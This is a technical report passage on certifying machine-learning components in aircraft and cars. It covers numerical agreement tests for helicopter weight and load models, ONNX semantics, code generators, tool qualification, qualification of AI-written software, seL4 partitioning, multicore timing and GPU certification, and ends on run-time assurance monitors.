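With this method, the implementers only compare two sets of outputs, so they don't need the correct answers or even the accuracy requirements. An avionics supplier could make the comparison without access to the aircraft maker's labelled flight data.

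### Two helicopter models

The model in the first test case estimates an aircraft's weight in flight from 20 measurements taken at each of 16 moments. It has three LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which process sequences, followed by one dense layer. The model in the second estimates mechanical loads with three dense layers and ReLU activations. The team trained both models in Keras with FP32 numbers, and tested the first on 4,288 samples and the second on 2,000.

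For each model, the team calculated the allowed difference, ε, under each accuracy measure and kept the smallest. The strictest measure for both models was R², roughly the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. The weight model scored 0.841 against a required 0.83, which gave an ε of 0.008. The loads model scored 0.821 against a required 0.80, which gave an ε of 0.015.

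The team then ran both models on an Intel server in various number formats, using a modified version of ONNX Runtime, a general-purpose inference engine. They also generated C code and ran it in FP32 on the NXP T1042, an embedded processor. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model and the paper's conclusion.

| Version | Weight model (limit 0.008) | Loads model (limit 0.015) |
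|---|---|---|
| FP64, server | 0.0000006, pass | Not reported |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| FP32, generated C on T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| FP16, server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| BF16 (FP32 cut to 16 bits), server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
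| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Changing the processor and replacing the engine with generated code had almost no effect. On the T1042, the largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The number format mattered far more, though FP64 came only slightly closer to the trained model than FP32, because the trained model's outputs contain FP32 rounding errors that a more exact calculation doesn't reproduce.

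BF16 and 14-bit integers fail on the loads model even though their difference of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. The paper doesn't explain why.

The limits are also too loose. The paper calculates how much ε can raise the mean squared error, and so lower R², from the trained model's bias, an average in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the trained model is wrong by +0.1 on one input and −0.1 on another, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.01. If the target model's errors are +0.11 and −0.11, the mean squared error rises by 0.0021, but the paper's formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001.

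Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error, in which errors can't cancel, makes the formula safe. With the paper's published figures, the limit drops to about 0.003 for both models. The FP32 versions still pass easily, but the weight model in FP16 becomes borderline. The two odd failures are now correct verdicts.

The team also compared outputs only on the test data and did not prove that ε holds for every possible input. If the 4,288 weight samples were independent and representative, finding none that exceeded ε would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one input in 1,400 does. A program that runs once a second could still exceed ε two or three times an hour. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest either a proof or a stated probability limit with its own sampling plan. They also doubt that the accuracy test set, which EASA's guidance specifies for this check,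 is always the right choice, because data chosen to represent normal flights may contain few of the values that cause overflow or bad rounding.

### ONNX as a model description

The team described their models in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely supported file format. An ONNX file contains a graph whose nodes each identify an operator and its version, along with the parameters and their data types. The ONNX project publishes one document that defines what the graphs mean and separate files that define the syntax.

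These definitions are not yet precise enough. Valot and colleagues find that ONNX more or less reaches SL0, although some operators lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it records number formats without defining what happens when a result is out of range. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which describes a standard for stating properties to prove about networks, calls ONNX's semantics informal and constantly evolving. By 2023, ONNX's maintainers had issued 18 operator sets with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). A project can keep to one version, but its exporter and code generator must still interpret it the same way.

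Passing ONNX's own checker isn't strong evidence that a model follows the ONNX specification. ONNX's security documentation warns that a model can pass and still contain nodes that break the specification, and that loading a file doesn't automatically run the checker.

A working group called Safe ONNX (SONNX) is writing a *profile*, a restricted version of the ONNX format with stricter definitions. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the University of Minho among the participants. The group wants to meet industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard, according to the programme of DATE's 2026 workshop *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*.

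The group describes each operator in words, in mathematics and through examples. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code accompanying a 2026 conference paper, adds two formal versions of some operators, written for the proof tool Why3. The abstract version defines the operator mathematically, and the concrete version specifies the loops and memory layout. Automatic provers check that the concrete version follows the abstract one, and Why3 then generates C code from the concrete version.

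So far the project includes basic operators such as addition and the sigmoid function, and a specification for logistic regression, a very simple model. The proofs apply to the Why3 program, so developers still need evidence that the C code and the compiled program match it. The verified code could still be useful as a test *oracle*, a trusted source of correct answers. Engineers would run it and a faster implementation on the same inputs and compare the results. This resembles Valot's comparison, except that the reference is a precisely defined calculation instead of the training framework's output.

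### Generated C or a general-purpose engine

A general-purpose engine such as ONNX Runtime reads the model file on the target computer and determines how to execute it. A code generator does this work in advance and produces C code for one particular network. Valot's team used three generators: the open-source tools ACETONE and onnx2c, and SCADE, a commercial design tool common in avionics.

Generated C is easier to trace because each layer can have its own section of code, with fixed array sizes and a link to its node in the model description. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, want each layer to keep the same label from the trained model to the source code. They are helping to develop Aidge, a French open-source platform for this purpose. They object that mainstream frameworks rely on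 proprietary or opaque modules to deploy models on the target hardware.

Optimising compilers cause a similar problem. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, explain that TVM, a compiler for neural networks, transforms the model so many times that tracing it through the steps becomes complex, and gives users little detailed control. They wrote a simpler compiler for one accelerator. It pads each matrix to a size the hardware accepts, splits it into blocks and converts the blocks to binary. Engineers can inspect the output of each step. The researchers have tested the compiler on simulators with LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

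C generators support far fewer operators than general-purpose engines. None of the generators that Valot's team considered for the weight model supported its LSTM operator, so the engineers rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE and generated the C from that. Rebuilding by hand creates another opportunity for mistakes. The team also reports that exported ONNX files always needed changes before the generators could use them.

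A general-purpose engine is usually faster than generated code, because its routines are carefully tuned and it can merge several operators into one. Valot's team compiled their C code with optimisation turned off and published no timings. But engineers can more easily work out the longest time that the simple loops in generated code could take. Generated code is also smaller, because it includes only the operators the network uses. With a general-purpose engine, developers working to DO-178C would have to remove the unused code or show that it can't run.

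### How far this scales

The amount of code needed to run a model depends on how many different operations the model uses and hardly at all on how many parameters it has. Language models with billions of parameters repeat nearly identical layers dozens of times. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy published a program that runs models with the Llama 2 design in about 700 lines of C, which people could review in days.

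Running the model fast enough is much harder. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes in FP32 and needs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations to produce each *token* (a word or part of a word). Plain C code that manages a billion operations per second would take 14 seconds per token. Developers therefore use accelerators, heavily optimised code and number formats as small as 4 bits, which makes both tracing and numerical agreement harder.

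The margin method also fits such models less well. A language model chooses each token based partly on the tokens it has already produced. If two candidates score almost equally, a rounding difference can change the choice, and everything after it may be different. Engineers can still compare scores given the same preceding text, but a small bound on the differences doesn't limit how far two complete answers can diverge. *Mixture-of-experts* models have a similar weakness earlier in the calculation, where a small difference can send a token to another part of the network.

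According to speaker abstracts published by DATE, industrial teams typically deploy feedforward networks, which have no memory or branching, and current embedded tools don't readily support more complex control such as mixtures of experts. Valot's results are good evidence for small networks that estimate a physical quantity, but not yet for large language models.

### When a tool needs qualification

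Exporters, code generators and compilers may themselves contain faults. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification aims to provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, in the words of the standard quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. DO-330 describes how to provide this confidence.

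Three criteria determine how demanding the qualification must be. Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could only miss an error, such as a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 covers the same kind of tool when the developer also uses its result to justify dropping some other check.

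The criterion and the software level together give a *tool qualification level* (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems and Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, give these combinations:

| Criterion | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and replaces other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
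| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon explains criterion 2 by noting that DO-178C uses successive "filters" to catch errors. A developer who removes one filter because a tool is thorough needs more confidence in that tool. At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. If the supplier can't provide this evidence, the developer can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 but must restore the filter.

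The tool's user writes down what the project needs from the tool, installs it in the environment where engineers will use it, and tests it there. Qualification applies to a particular use, so a certificate from another project isn't enough by itself. The tools that build or check a tool may need qualification too. FAS's *FTP1009 Rev 6*, a paper that answers an industry question, says that for TQL-1 to TQL-4 these supporting tools need qualification if nobody verifies their output.

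ISO 26262 assigns each tool a *tool confidence level* (TCL), from TCL1, the least demanding, to TCL3, the most demanding. Engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error in a safety-related item. If it could, they estimate how likely the rest of the project is to prevent or detect that error. High confidence gives TCL1, which needs no qualification, medium confidence gives TCL2, and low confidence gives TCL3. To qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, developers can cite experience with it, assess how its maker developed it, test it, or show that it was developed to a safety standard. For the highest automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), the standard recommends testing or development to a safety standard over the other two methods.

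### Exporters, compilers, frameworks and proof checkers

An exporter meets criterion 1 if developers build the airborne code from its file without checking the file. They can avoid qualifying the exporter by verifying that the file has the right operators, connections and parameters, and by comparing the exported model's outputs with the trained model's. The same applies to a code generator, except that people can also review the code it produces.

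Developers don't normally qualify compilers under DO-178C, because they test the compiled program, and those tests should reveal compiler errors. This argument is weaker for neural networks. A couple of test inputs can run every line of a dense layer's code, so the tests could easily miss a compiler error that affects only certain values. Comparing thousands of the compiled network's outputs with those the model description specifies would give much better evidence.

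LLVM, a set of compiler components used in many products, has no shared structure for assurance arguments and qualification records. For this reason, its contributors have formed a group to support its use under standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262.

A training framework produces a model's parameters and often calculates its test scores too. Nobody can usefully review the parameters line by line, but separate tests check the resulting model, so developers may not need to qualify the training code. If a bug makes the framework skip difficult images during testing, however, the reported accuracy will be too high and the framework will fail to detect the model's errors on those images. Scoring the outputs again with a small independent program would be much easier than qualifying a framework such as PyTorch.

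Proof tools also fall under criteria 2 and 3. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, so developers can use proofs as evidence. The tool that checks a proof needs TQL-5 if the proof replaces only a review of the same code. It needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B if the developer also drops tests because of the proof.

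*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors, lists what qualification would require of a research project. The tool's developers would have to document its intended behaviour and limits, plan its verification, manage reported problems and control which version engineers use. A release that changes the tool's capabilities might need to be qualified again, which is a serious burden for a tool that changes quickly.

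Some proof systems use one program to search for a proof and another to check it, so that only the checker needs qualification. The search program can be large and unreliable, because the small checker verifies every step of the finished proof. An AI system could therefore do the searching. People would still have to confirm that the proved statement is the one they needed.

### Host software written by AI

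The same reasoning applies when an AI system writes the host software. DO-178C requires reviews, tests and coverage analysis, rather than qualifying human programmers, because anyone can make mistakes. A project can apply all of these checks to code from a language model. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA writes that AI tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without this verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

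Suppose a language model writes the monitor that checks the runway's direction, and engineers review the code, test it and measure coverage as they would for a colleague's work. The language model needs no qualification because the engineers have dropped no checks. If they skip the code review because the model is usually right, it falls under criterion 1 and must be qualified to TQL-1 at DAL A. If a second model reviews the code in place of a person, that model must be qualified to TQL-5 or TQL-4 because it could miss an error.

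Current language models seem unable to meet TQL-1. The tool's developer would need detailed requirements for the tool, traced to its design and code, but most of a language model's behaviour comes from its parameters. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) asks whether such tools can be qualified at all, since their results are probabilistic and qualified tools are expected to behave predictably. Fixing the model version and random seed would make the same prompt give the same answer, but an engineer still wouldn't know how good the answer to a new prompt would be.

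Qualifying an AI reviewer at TQL-5 seems more realistic, because the evidence mainly concerns whether the tool does the job the user needs. A team could plant 300 faults in code. If the reviewer found them all, its miss rate would be below about 1% at 95% confidence, provided the planted faults resembled real ones. No regulator appears to have announced accepting a language model on this basis.

Even complete verification can lose some of its value when AI does most of the development and testing. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the requirement the same way twice. For example, it could leave out the step that handles bearings on either side of north and write no test that crosses north. Using a different model for the tests would help only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. People may also review less carefully when a tool produces code much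 faster than they can read it. Teams would need to record which requirements, code and tests came from AI to tell where a person has checked the work.

There is little published evidence on how well AI writes safety-critical code. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) examined C++ code that ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot wrote to calculate a checksum, a number that reveals whether data has changed in transit. A static analysis tool counted violations of MISRA C++, a set of rules that restricts error-prone uses of the language. The study covers one common function and the chatbots of mid-2025, so it can't show how today's models perform on a whole monitor or inference engine. MISRA compliance also doesn't establish that code meets its requirements, since a monitor can follow every rule and still use the wrong north reference.

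The 2026 material is mostly about procedure. At a June workshop of the ELISA project on Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier suggested that AI could write missing requirements for existing code or turn plain-language descriptions into tests. He also asked whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and missed errors to expect. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) notes that the draft ISO 22440 standard has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. To judge how much checking AI-written host software needs, developers would instead want a study that counts the faults left in AI-written and human-written code after both have gone through the same DO-178C process.

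## Operating systems, processors and accelerators that run the model

A model's code usually shares a computer with other programs. In the runway design backed by radio guidance, the network needs only DAL C, while the comparator that checks it needs DAL A. Running both on one computer saves weight, power and wiring, but a fault in the network's code could overwrite the comparator's data or use up its processor time.

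### Sharing a computer between levels

The processor's *memory management unit* prevents the overwriting. The operating system gives each program a table of the memory it may use, and the unit checks every access against that table. If the inference engine tries to write to the comparator's map data, the processor blocks the instruction and returns control to the operating system. Accelerators and network cards can also use *direct memory access* (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. A separate unit, the IOMMU, can check these accesses in the same way.

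To stop one program from taking another's processor time, avionics engineers use ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that divide a computer into *partitions*. Each partition has its own memory and fixed slots in a repeating schedule. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds (ms), for example, the comparator might get 10 ms, the radio guidance 20 ms and the network 60 ms, with 10 ms spare. When the network's slot ends, the operating system stops it, even if it hasn't finished. The comparator then starts on time, but it has to recognise when the latest runway position is missing or out of date.

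A *hypervisor* does the same for whole operating systems by running each one in its own *virtual machine*. A car maker can run Linux in one virtual machine, for its wide choice of accelerator drivers, and run the braking software on a small real-time system in another.

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) defines *robust partitioning*, which is what a developer has to show before a low-level AI program can safely run beside a high-level controller:

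- The AI program can't alter the controller's code, data, inputs or outputs.
- It can't use more than its share of memory and other common resources.
- A failure in hardware that only the AI program uses doesn't harm the controller.
- Each program stays within its allotted time, however busy the other processor cores are.

The software that enforces this needs at least the controller's level.

### seL4 and what its proofs assume

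seL4 has the strongest evidence for its memory protection of any operating system. It is a *microkernel*, an operating system core reduced to the few functions that need full control of the processor. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream systems have tens of millions. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), this small size made it possible to prove, with a computer checking each step, that the C code follows its specification. The first proof took 11 person-years and covered 8,500 lines. For some processors, further proofs show that the compiled program matches the C code, and that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

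The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work correctly, and so must the start-up code, the code that manages caches and, on Arm processors, about 340 lines of assembly code. The most awkward assumption for AI is that devices with direct memory access (DMA) are either absent or well behaved, because an accelerator has this access. If its driver sends it a wrong address, it could overwrite the kernel. An IOMMU could prevent this, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs covers the use of one.

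The proofs also apply to only one processor core, and researchers are still working on a multicore version. They have made progress on controlling processor time. A newer version of seL4 can limit a program to a set budget, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. In Heiser's example, a network driver with this budget can interrupt a control loop that needs 20 ms of processing every 100 ms. Even if the driver always uses its full 20%, the loop finishes after about 25 ms. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a completed correctness proof for this newer version on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way.

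Several recent faults in seL4 were in code that its proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a fix for a crash on Arm systems that use several cores and virtual machines. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another crash, on x86 processors with virtual machines, that had been possible since version 4.0.0. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers audited unproved code for release 17.0.0 and fixed more faults, some of which Anthropic had reported. An AI computer is likely to need several cores, an accelerator and perhaps Linux in a virtual machine, so much of what it relies on would be outside the proofs.

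A proof also doesn't replace approval. NIO sells electric cars that use seL4, but to use seL4 at DAL A, a developer would still need the plans, traces and other evidence that DO-178C requires.

### What a certificate covers

Suppliers of real-time operating systems often advertise an assurance level. In a vendor's slides titled *Safely Utilizing AI for Avionics and Pilot Operations*, Jaenicke (2025) says that Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178 tuMP is certified to isolate programs up to DAL A, and that Merlin Labs chose it for an automated pilot. Aviation regulators approve equipment and aircraft, so an operating system's assurance level is tied to a particular processor, configuration and product.

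One such approval is for a cockpit display from Collins Aerospace. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024), a company release, says this was the first FAA equipment approval for a multicore processor with every core in use, and that the cores can run programs at all DALs at the same time. This is good evidence that programs can share a multicore chip, but another company can't simply reuse the timing evidence for a different chip.

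In industry and the car sector, private assessors certify operating systems as separate products. TÜV Rheinland has certified QNX OS for Safety to SIL 3 and ASIL D. Linux products from Red Hat and Elektrobit have been assessed at ASIL B. Nvidia announced in January 2025 that DriveOS 6.0, its operating system for vehicle computers, would conform to ASIL D. A car maker still needs the certificate and safety manual to find out which version, processor and components the level covers. A certificate for a kernel doesn't cover the graphics driver or inference library that runs on it.

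These products are usually *safety elements out of context*, ISO 26262's term for components that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle they will go into. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and operating conditions and develops the component to meet them. As with the Synopsys circuit, the car maker has to check that these assumptions hold.

Suppose an AI chip's self-test finds a fault within 100 ms and the chip reports it within another 50 ms. The supplier assumed that a car could tolerate a fault for 300 ms before anyone was in danger. In one car, the limit is 200 ms, and the brake controller needs 80 ms to switch to its fallback. The total is 230 ms, which exceeds the limit even though the chip works as certified. The car maker would have to find a faster fallback or run the self-test more often.

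### How long the code can take

Engineers can be sure that code will meet its deadline only if they know its *worst-case execution time* (WCET), an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. One way to find it is static analysis, in which a tool determines how often each loop in the compiled program can repeat, then uses a model of the processor to add up the instruction times along the slowest path. Most neural networks suit this method because their loops have fixed lengths. Engineers can instead measure many runs and add a margin, but the slowest case might never occur during the tests.

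Static timing analysis needs accurate processor timings, which manufacturers don't always publish. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, researchers calculated timing bounds for seL4 on older Arm processors but couldn't maintain the analysis because Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser reports that they have since repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

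Multicore chips make the calculation harder. The cores usually share main memory, part of the *cache* (a small, fast memory for recently used data) and the *interconnect* (the wiring that carries requests between them). A program on one core can push another program's data out of the cache or delay its requests. This effect, called *interference*, can occur even between programs that never exchange data. Green Hills Software notes that memory management units provide most of the separation of resources on a multicore chip, but that separating programs in time needs new techniques.

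Suppose a network has to process a camera frame every 33.3 ms. Its arithmetic takes 15 ms. For each frame, the core also fetches 40 megabytes of parameters from memory in 625,000 blocks of 64 bytes. When the other cores are idle, each fetch adds 20 nanoseconds (ns):

15 ms + 625,000 × 20 ns = 15 + 12.5 = 27.5 ms

The network meets its deadline. Now three other cores start reading heavily from memory, and the memory controller serves all four cores in turn. In the worst case, every fetch waits for one from each of the other cores and takes 80 ns:

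15 ms + 625,000 × 80 ns = 15 + 50 = 65 ms

The network now takes almost two frame periods, although its code and input haven't changed. Even one busy neighbour would raise the time to 40 ms.

Engineers can fix this by limiting the other cores. If these cores together make at most 250,000 fetches per frame, they delay the network by no more than 5 ms, and it finishes in 32.5 ms. The operating system can count the fetches and pause any core that exceeds its allowance. Engineers can also reserve part of the cache for the network, or leave the other cores idle while it runs, though idling them wastes much of the chip. Jaenicke, whose company sells a solution to the interference problem, argues in *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (Military Embedded Systems, 2021) that testing alone can't solve it. The argument is sound, because testers can't try every timing of requests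 from four cores.

### The multicore objectives

EASA's AMC 20-193 and its American counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), apply when at least two cores are active and the hardware or any of its software is at DAL C or above. The highest DAL on the chip determines which objectives apply.

| What the applicant must show | Highest level A or B | Highest level C |
|---|---|---|
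| The plans identify the chip, its active cores, its software and how programs share resources | Yes | Yes |
| The chip's settings allow the system to meet its requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers have found every possible source of interference and checked the protection against it | Yes | Optional if no programs need robust partitioning |
| Total demand never exceeds the capacity of the memory, interconnect and other resources | Yes | No |
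| Every program works and finishes on time with all the software running | Yes | Yes |
| Tests have exercised the exchange of data and control between programs | Yes | Yes |
| The equipment detects failures inside the chip and contains their effects | Yes | No |
| A final summary explains how the applicant met each objective | Yes | Yes |

With robust partitioning, a supplier can test each program and calculate its worst-case execution time (WCET) separately. Otherwise, any program that isn't protected from interference has to be tested on the final chip with all the others running. Developers are likely to retrain and replace an AI model more often than a flight controller, so without partitioning, each new model could mean repeating the controller's timing tests.

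A DAL C network alone on a chip avoids some of this work, but adding the DAL A comparator to the chip makes every objective apply. Neither document covers systems that move programs between cores at run time. Both also exclude simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs two or more programs at once. The FAA says regulators and industry don't yet know enough about simultaneous multithreading to write guidance.

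### ACETONE on four cores

ACETONE, one of the C code generators that Valot's team used, originally produced code for a single core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several cores. The extended tool treats each layer as a task with a known worst-case execution time (WCET) and each transfer between cores as a delay. Before generating the code, it assigns the layers to cores so that the last layer finishes as early as possible. No layer changes cores or is interrupted during execution, so the schedule meets AMC 20-193's assumption of static allocation.

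One study compared an exact search with two quicker methods for scheduling tasks across cores. One fills gaps in the schedule with smaller tasks, and the other repeats a layer on several cores when recalculating its result is faster than sending it. On random graphs of 50 tasks, the exact search took an average of at least 54 minutes and often reached its one-hour limit. With many cores, the duplication method found schedules with similar speed-ups in as little as a tenth of the time.

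They used LeNet-5 to show how the generator divides code between two cores. For the timing study, they used a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet, with two blocks of four parallel branches. The table gives processor cycles in billions.

| | One core | Four cores | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 8% |
| Calculated bound, parallel part | 4.81 | 2.60 | 46% |
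| Measured, whole network | 2.42 | 2.22 | 8% |
| Measured, parallel part | 0.272 | 0.186 | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two large layers near the start, which make up 83% of the calculated bound, have no parallel branches. The measured gain may be even smaller, about 4% rather than 8%, because in the paper's figures the parallel part saved only 0.086 billion cycles and the other layers took about as long as before.

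The bounds and the measurements also come from different processors, because the analysis tool doesn't support the chip used in the experiment. The bounds therefore can't show that the network would meet a deadline on that chip. The calculation accounts for interference only by adding a margin. In the experiment, the input layer took 3.4 times as long with four cores running as with one, so this margin might have to be large for some parts of the network.

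This network would take more than two seconds per image on a processor that runs a billion cycles a second. A camera system that handles thirty frames a second would need about seventy times that speed. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues think aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators and recommend multicore processors for small and medium networks, but larger networks will need other hardware.

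### Why GPUs are hard to certify

Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second needs around ten trillion operations per second. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can perform that many, but Daedalean explains in an appendix to their report why it prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips with circuits that engineers configure themselves.

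The main problem with GPUs is secrecy. A GPU's hardware and internal software schedule work across thousands of small processing units, and manufacturers treat this scheduling as a trade secret. One AMD design loads about 650 kilobytes of internal code that customers can't inspect. Drivers and mathematical libraries are often closed too, and their makers may fix faults without telling anyone. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements and partly reverse-engineered an open-source driver, but still couldn't get enough information for more than a basic safety analysis.

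GPU timing is also hard to predict. The chip changes its speed with temperature and power supply. Manufacturers sell chips with defective areas switched off, so two chips sold as the same product can route data differently and take different times to do the same work. Common AI software tests several versions of a routine when it starts and keeps the fastest, so the code that runs can depend on conditions at startup. The GPU can also use so much of the bandwidth to main memory that programs on the CPU slow down.

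Manufacturers replace GPU designs every few years, while an aircraft can fly for decades. Aviation buys too few chips to change this. European guidance on airborne hardware, the counterpart of the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), calls for developers to list a chip's known faults and, at the highest assurance levels, to consider how mature its design is. Daedalean found that such lists are rarely available for powerful GPUs.

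Daedalean's products use FPGAs, so it isn't neutral, but it doesn't consider GPUs impossible to certify. A group of GPU cores normally runs the same program on different data, almost in step. If an application uses only a few simple programs, engineers might find its timing easier to predict on a GPU than on a conventional multicore processor.

A chip with a manufacturing defect, or one hit by radiation, can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs and attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. That rate, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition but is about 300 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The comparison is rough because not every wrong result would endanger a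 vehicle, while Meta could count only the errors it noticed and cosmic radiation is stronger at cruising altitude than in a data centre.

### An accelerator that engineers can inspect

Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote their compiler for the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), which avoids much of the secrecy because its design is public and runs on an FPGA. Engineers can read the circuit description, simulate it cycle by cycle and trace a wrong result through the software and the hardware. Daedalean uses an accelerator inspired by the VTA.

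A processor starts the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) by sending it the address of a list of instructions. The VTA copies blocks of data into its own memory, multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products as 32-bit integers and writes the results back as 8-bit integers. By default, it holds about 262,000 weights (1,024 blocks of 16 by 16), so it would have to load a network with 100 million parameters in nearly 400 batches. The compiler fixes the order of these transfers in advance, so engineers can count them when calculating the worst-case execution time (WCET).

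Open designs also help with short product lives. The VTA originally depended on the TVM compiler, whose maintainers later dropped support for the VTA. Because the VTA's design was public, Faure-Gignoux and colleagues could write a replacement compiler.

Even after successful simulator runs, certification would require developers to provide evidence under DO-254 for the circuit and under DO-178C for the software. They would also have to analyse interference in main memory, because the VTA reads from it and shares it with the processor.

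### Using an accelerator without trusting it

Developers who need a GPU can start by restricting how programs use it. Vulkan SC, which the industry group Khronos released in 2022, is a version of the Vulkan graphics and computing interface for safety-critical systems. Developers compile all GPU programs in advance and reserve memory at the start, so the driver has less to do while the system is running. This makes the driver easier to test and its timing more predictable, but it doesn't show how the GPU schedules tasks internally.

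Running each calculation twice and comparing the results can catch a random hardware error. It does little against a fault in the driver or chip design, which can produce the same wrong answer both times. It also doubles the work, so the network in the timing example would take 55 ms on one core and miss its deadline.

For a dense layer, a checksum takes much less computation. If *W* is the table of weights and *x* the input, the outputs of *Wx* must add up to the column totals of *W* multiplied by *x*. Take a layer with weights (2, −1) and (3, 1), no bias, and input (1, 3). Its outputs, before ReLU, are −1 and 6, which add up to 5. The column totals are 5 and 0, and 5 × 1 + 0 × 3 is also 5. If the chip had returned 7 instead of 6, the outputs would add up to 6 and the check would fail. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check adds about 1,000 multiplications to the layer's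 million. Engineers have to allow for rounding in floating-point arithmetic, so very small errors can pass.

In a *known-answer test*, the computer regularly processes a stored input and compares the output with the correct one. The VTA compiler already produces a file of expected results that could be used for this. Using one frame in every thirty for a test would find many permanent faults within a second, but would usually miss an error that affects only a single camera frame. It would also miss a defect in a part of the chip that isn't used to process the test image.

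Millions of GPUs run every day, so they build up service history quickly. A data centre could accumulate in days the roughly 300,000 error-free hours needed to support, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Those hours count only if the chip, driver and workload are close to those in the vehicle, and if someone checked the results, since a gamer who sees one wrong pixel is unlikely to report it.

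Developers can also treat the accelerator as untrusted and keep it at a low assurance level. This works best when the accelerator is in a separate box and sends its results to the controller over an ordinary avionics data link. The objectives of AMC 20-193 don't apply to interactions between cores connected only by such a link, because the cores share no memory or cache. The controller sets a deadline for each result, rejects any that arrive late or in the wrong format, and continues without them. A faulty accelerator then can't overwrite the controller's memory or delay it, but it can still send a wrong runway position on time and in the correct format.

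## Monitors and fallback controllers that limit what the model can do

To catch a wrong runway position, engineers add a monitor that checks whether the vehicle can stay safe if it acts on the model's output, and a fallback controller that takes over if the vehicle can't. This arrangement is called *run-time assurance*. The monitor and the fallback need full assurance, but engineers don't have to prove that the model is always right.

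### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the *Simplex architecture* for control systems. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in a 2001 paper, using a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

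Sha explained the principle with sorting. Suppose one sorting program is fast but unverified, and another uses bubble sort, which is slow but easy to prove correct. The fast program sorts the list first, and bubble sort then runs on the result. If a list of 1,000 items is already in order, bubble sort confirms this with 999 comparisons. If the fast program failed, bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons, but it still sorts the list correctly. The fast program can rearrange items but not alter them, and a timer stops it if it hangs.

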